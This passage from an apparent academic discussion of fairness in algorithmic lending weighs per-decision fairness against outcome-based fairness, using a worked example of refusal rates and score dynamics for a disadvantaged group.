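One position is that fairness criteria should apply to the decisions themselves. A person who would repay but is refused a loan has a complaint today, and someone else's higher score in ten years does not resolve it. Tang and colleagues call such views local because they limit justice to the people in a particular relationship, here the lender and its applicants. A local view also places fewer demands on the lender, which controls its approvals but not the schools and wages that affect whether borrowers fall back. It does not require a forecast of how scores will respond, which nobody can yet make reliably. Its weakness is that a lender can satisfy it by levelling down, or by making loans that lower group B's scores.

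The opposing view is that a lending rule should be judged by its results, since people worry about unfair algorithms mainly because they expect such algorithms to entrench inequality. Zezulka and Genin hold a version of this view. The simplest version would allow the lender that turns away 61 per cent of the people in group B who would repay, and it depends on forecasts that can be wrong.

Somerstep and colleagues show that lending decisions can sometimes be fair both at each step and at the end. But a combination of fairness requirements may have no solution, as in the two-score example, or may need group-specific rules that a for-profit American lender cannot use. Gohar and colleagues conclude that the tension between the two kinds of fairness needs more research.

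The two diverge most clearly in the early rounds. Until group B's true positive rate catches up under the fixed 18 per cent rule, the lender refuses about 390 more would-be repayers per 1,000 members of group B than it would at equal rates. A recomputed rule that still approves all High applicants leads to the same stationary state without these extra refusals, so group B's later gain does not depend on them. They do save the lender money, because they lower the price of fairness in the first round from 80 to 36 per cent. That may justify the early gap in true positive rates if the lender could not survive the larger loss, but the justification then rests on the lender's finances.

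Group B is still better off than under profit-maximising from the first round, at 45 per cent against 33, so someone who asks only whether the rule harms anyone in group B could accept it, but someone who thinks applicants are owed equal treatment could not. The benefit of equal rates also depends on the forecast. If a round is a five-year loan, nearly 60 per cent of the extra refusals happen in the first 15 years, and most of the benefit goes to people who apply later. If the dynamics change first, that benefit may never arrive, but the people who were refused will still have gone without loans.
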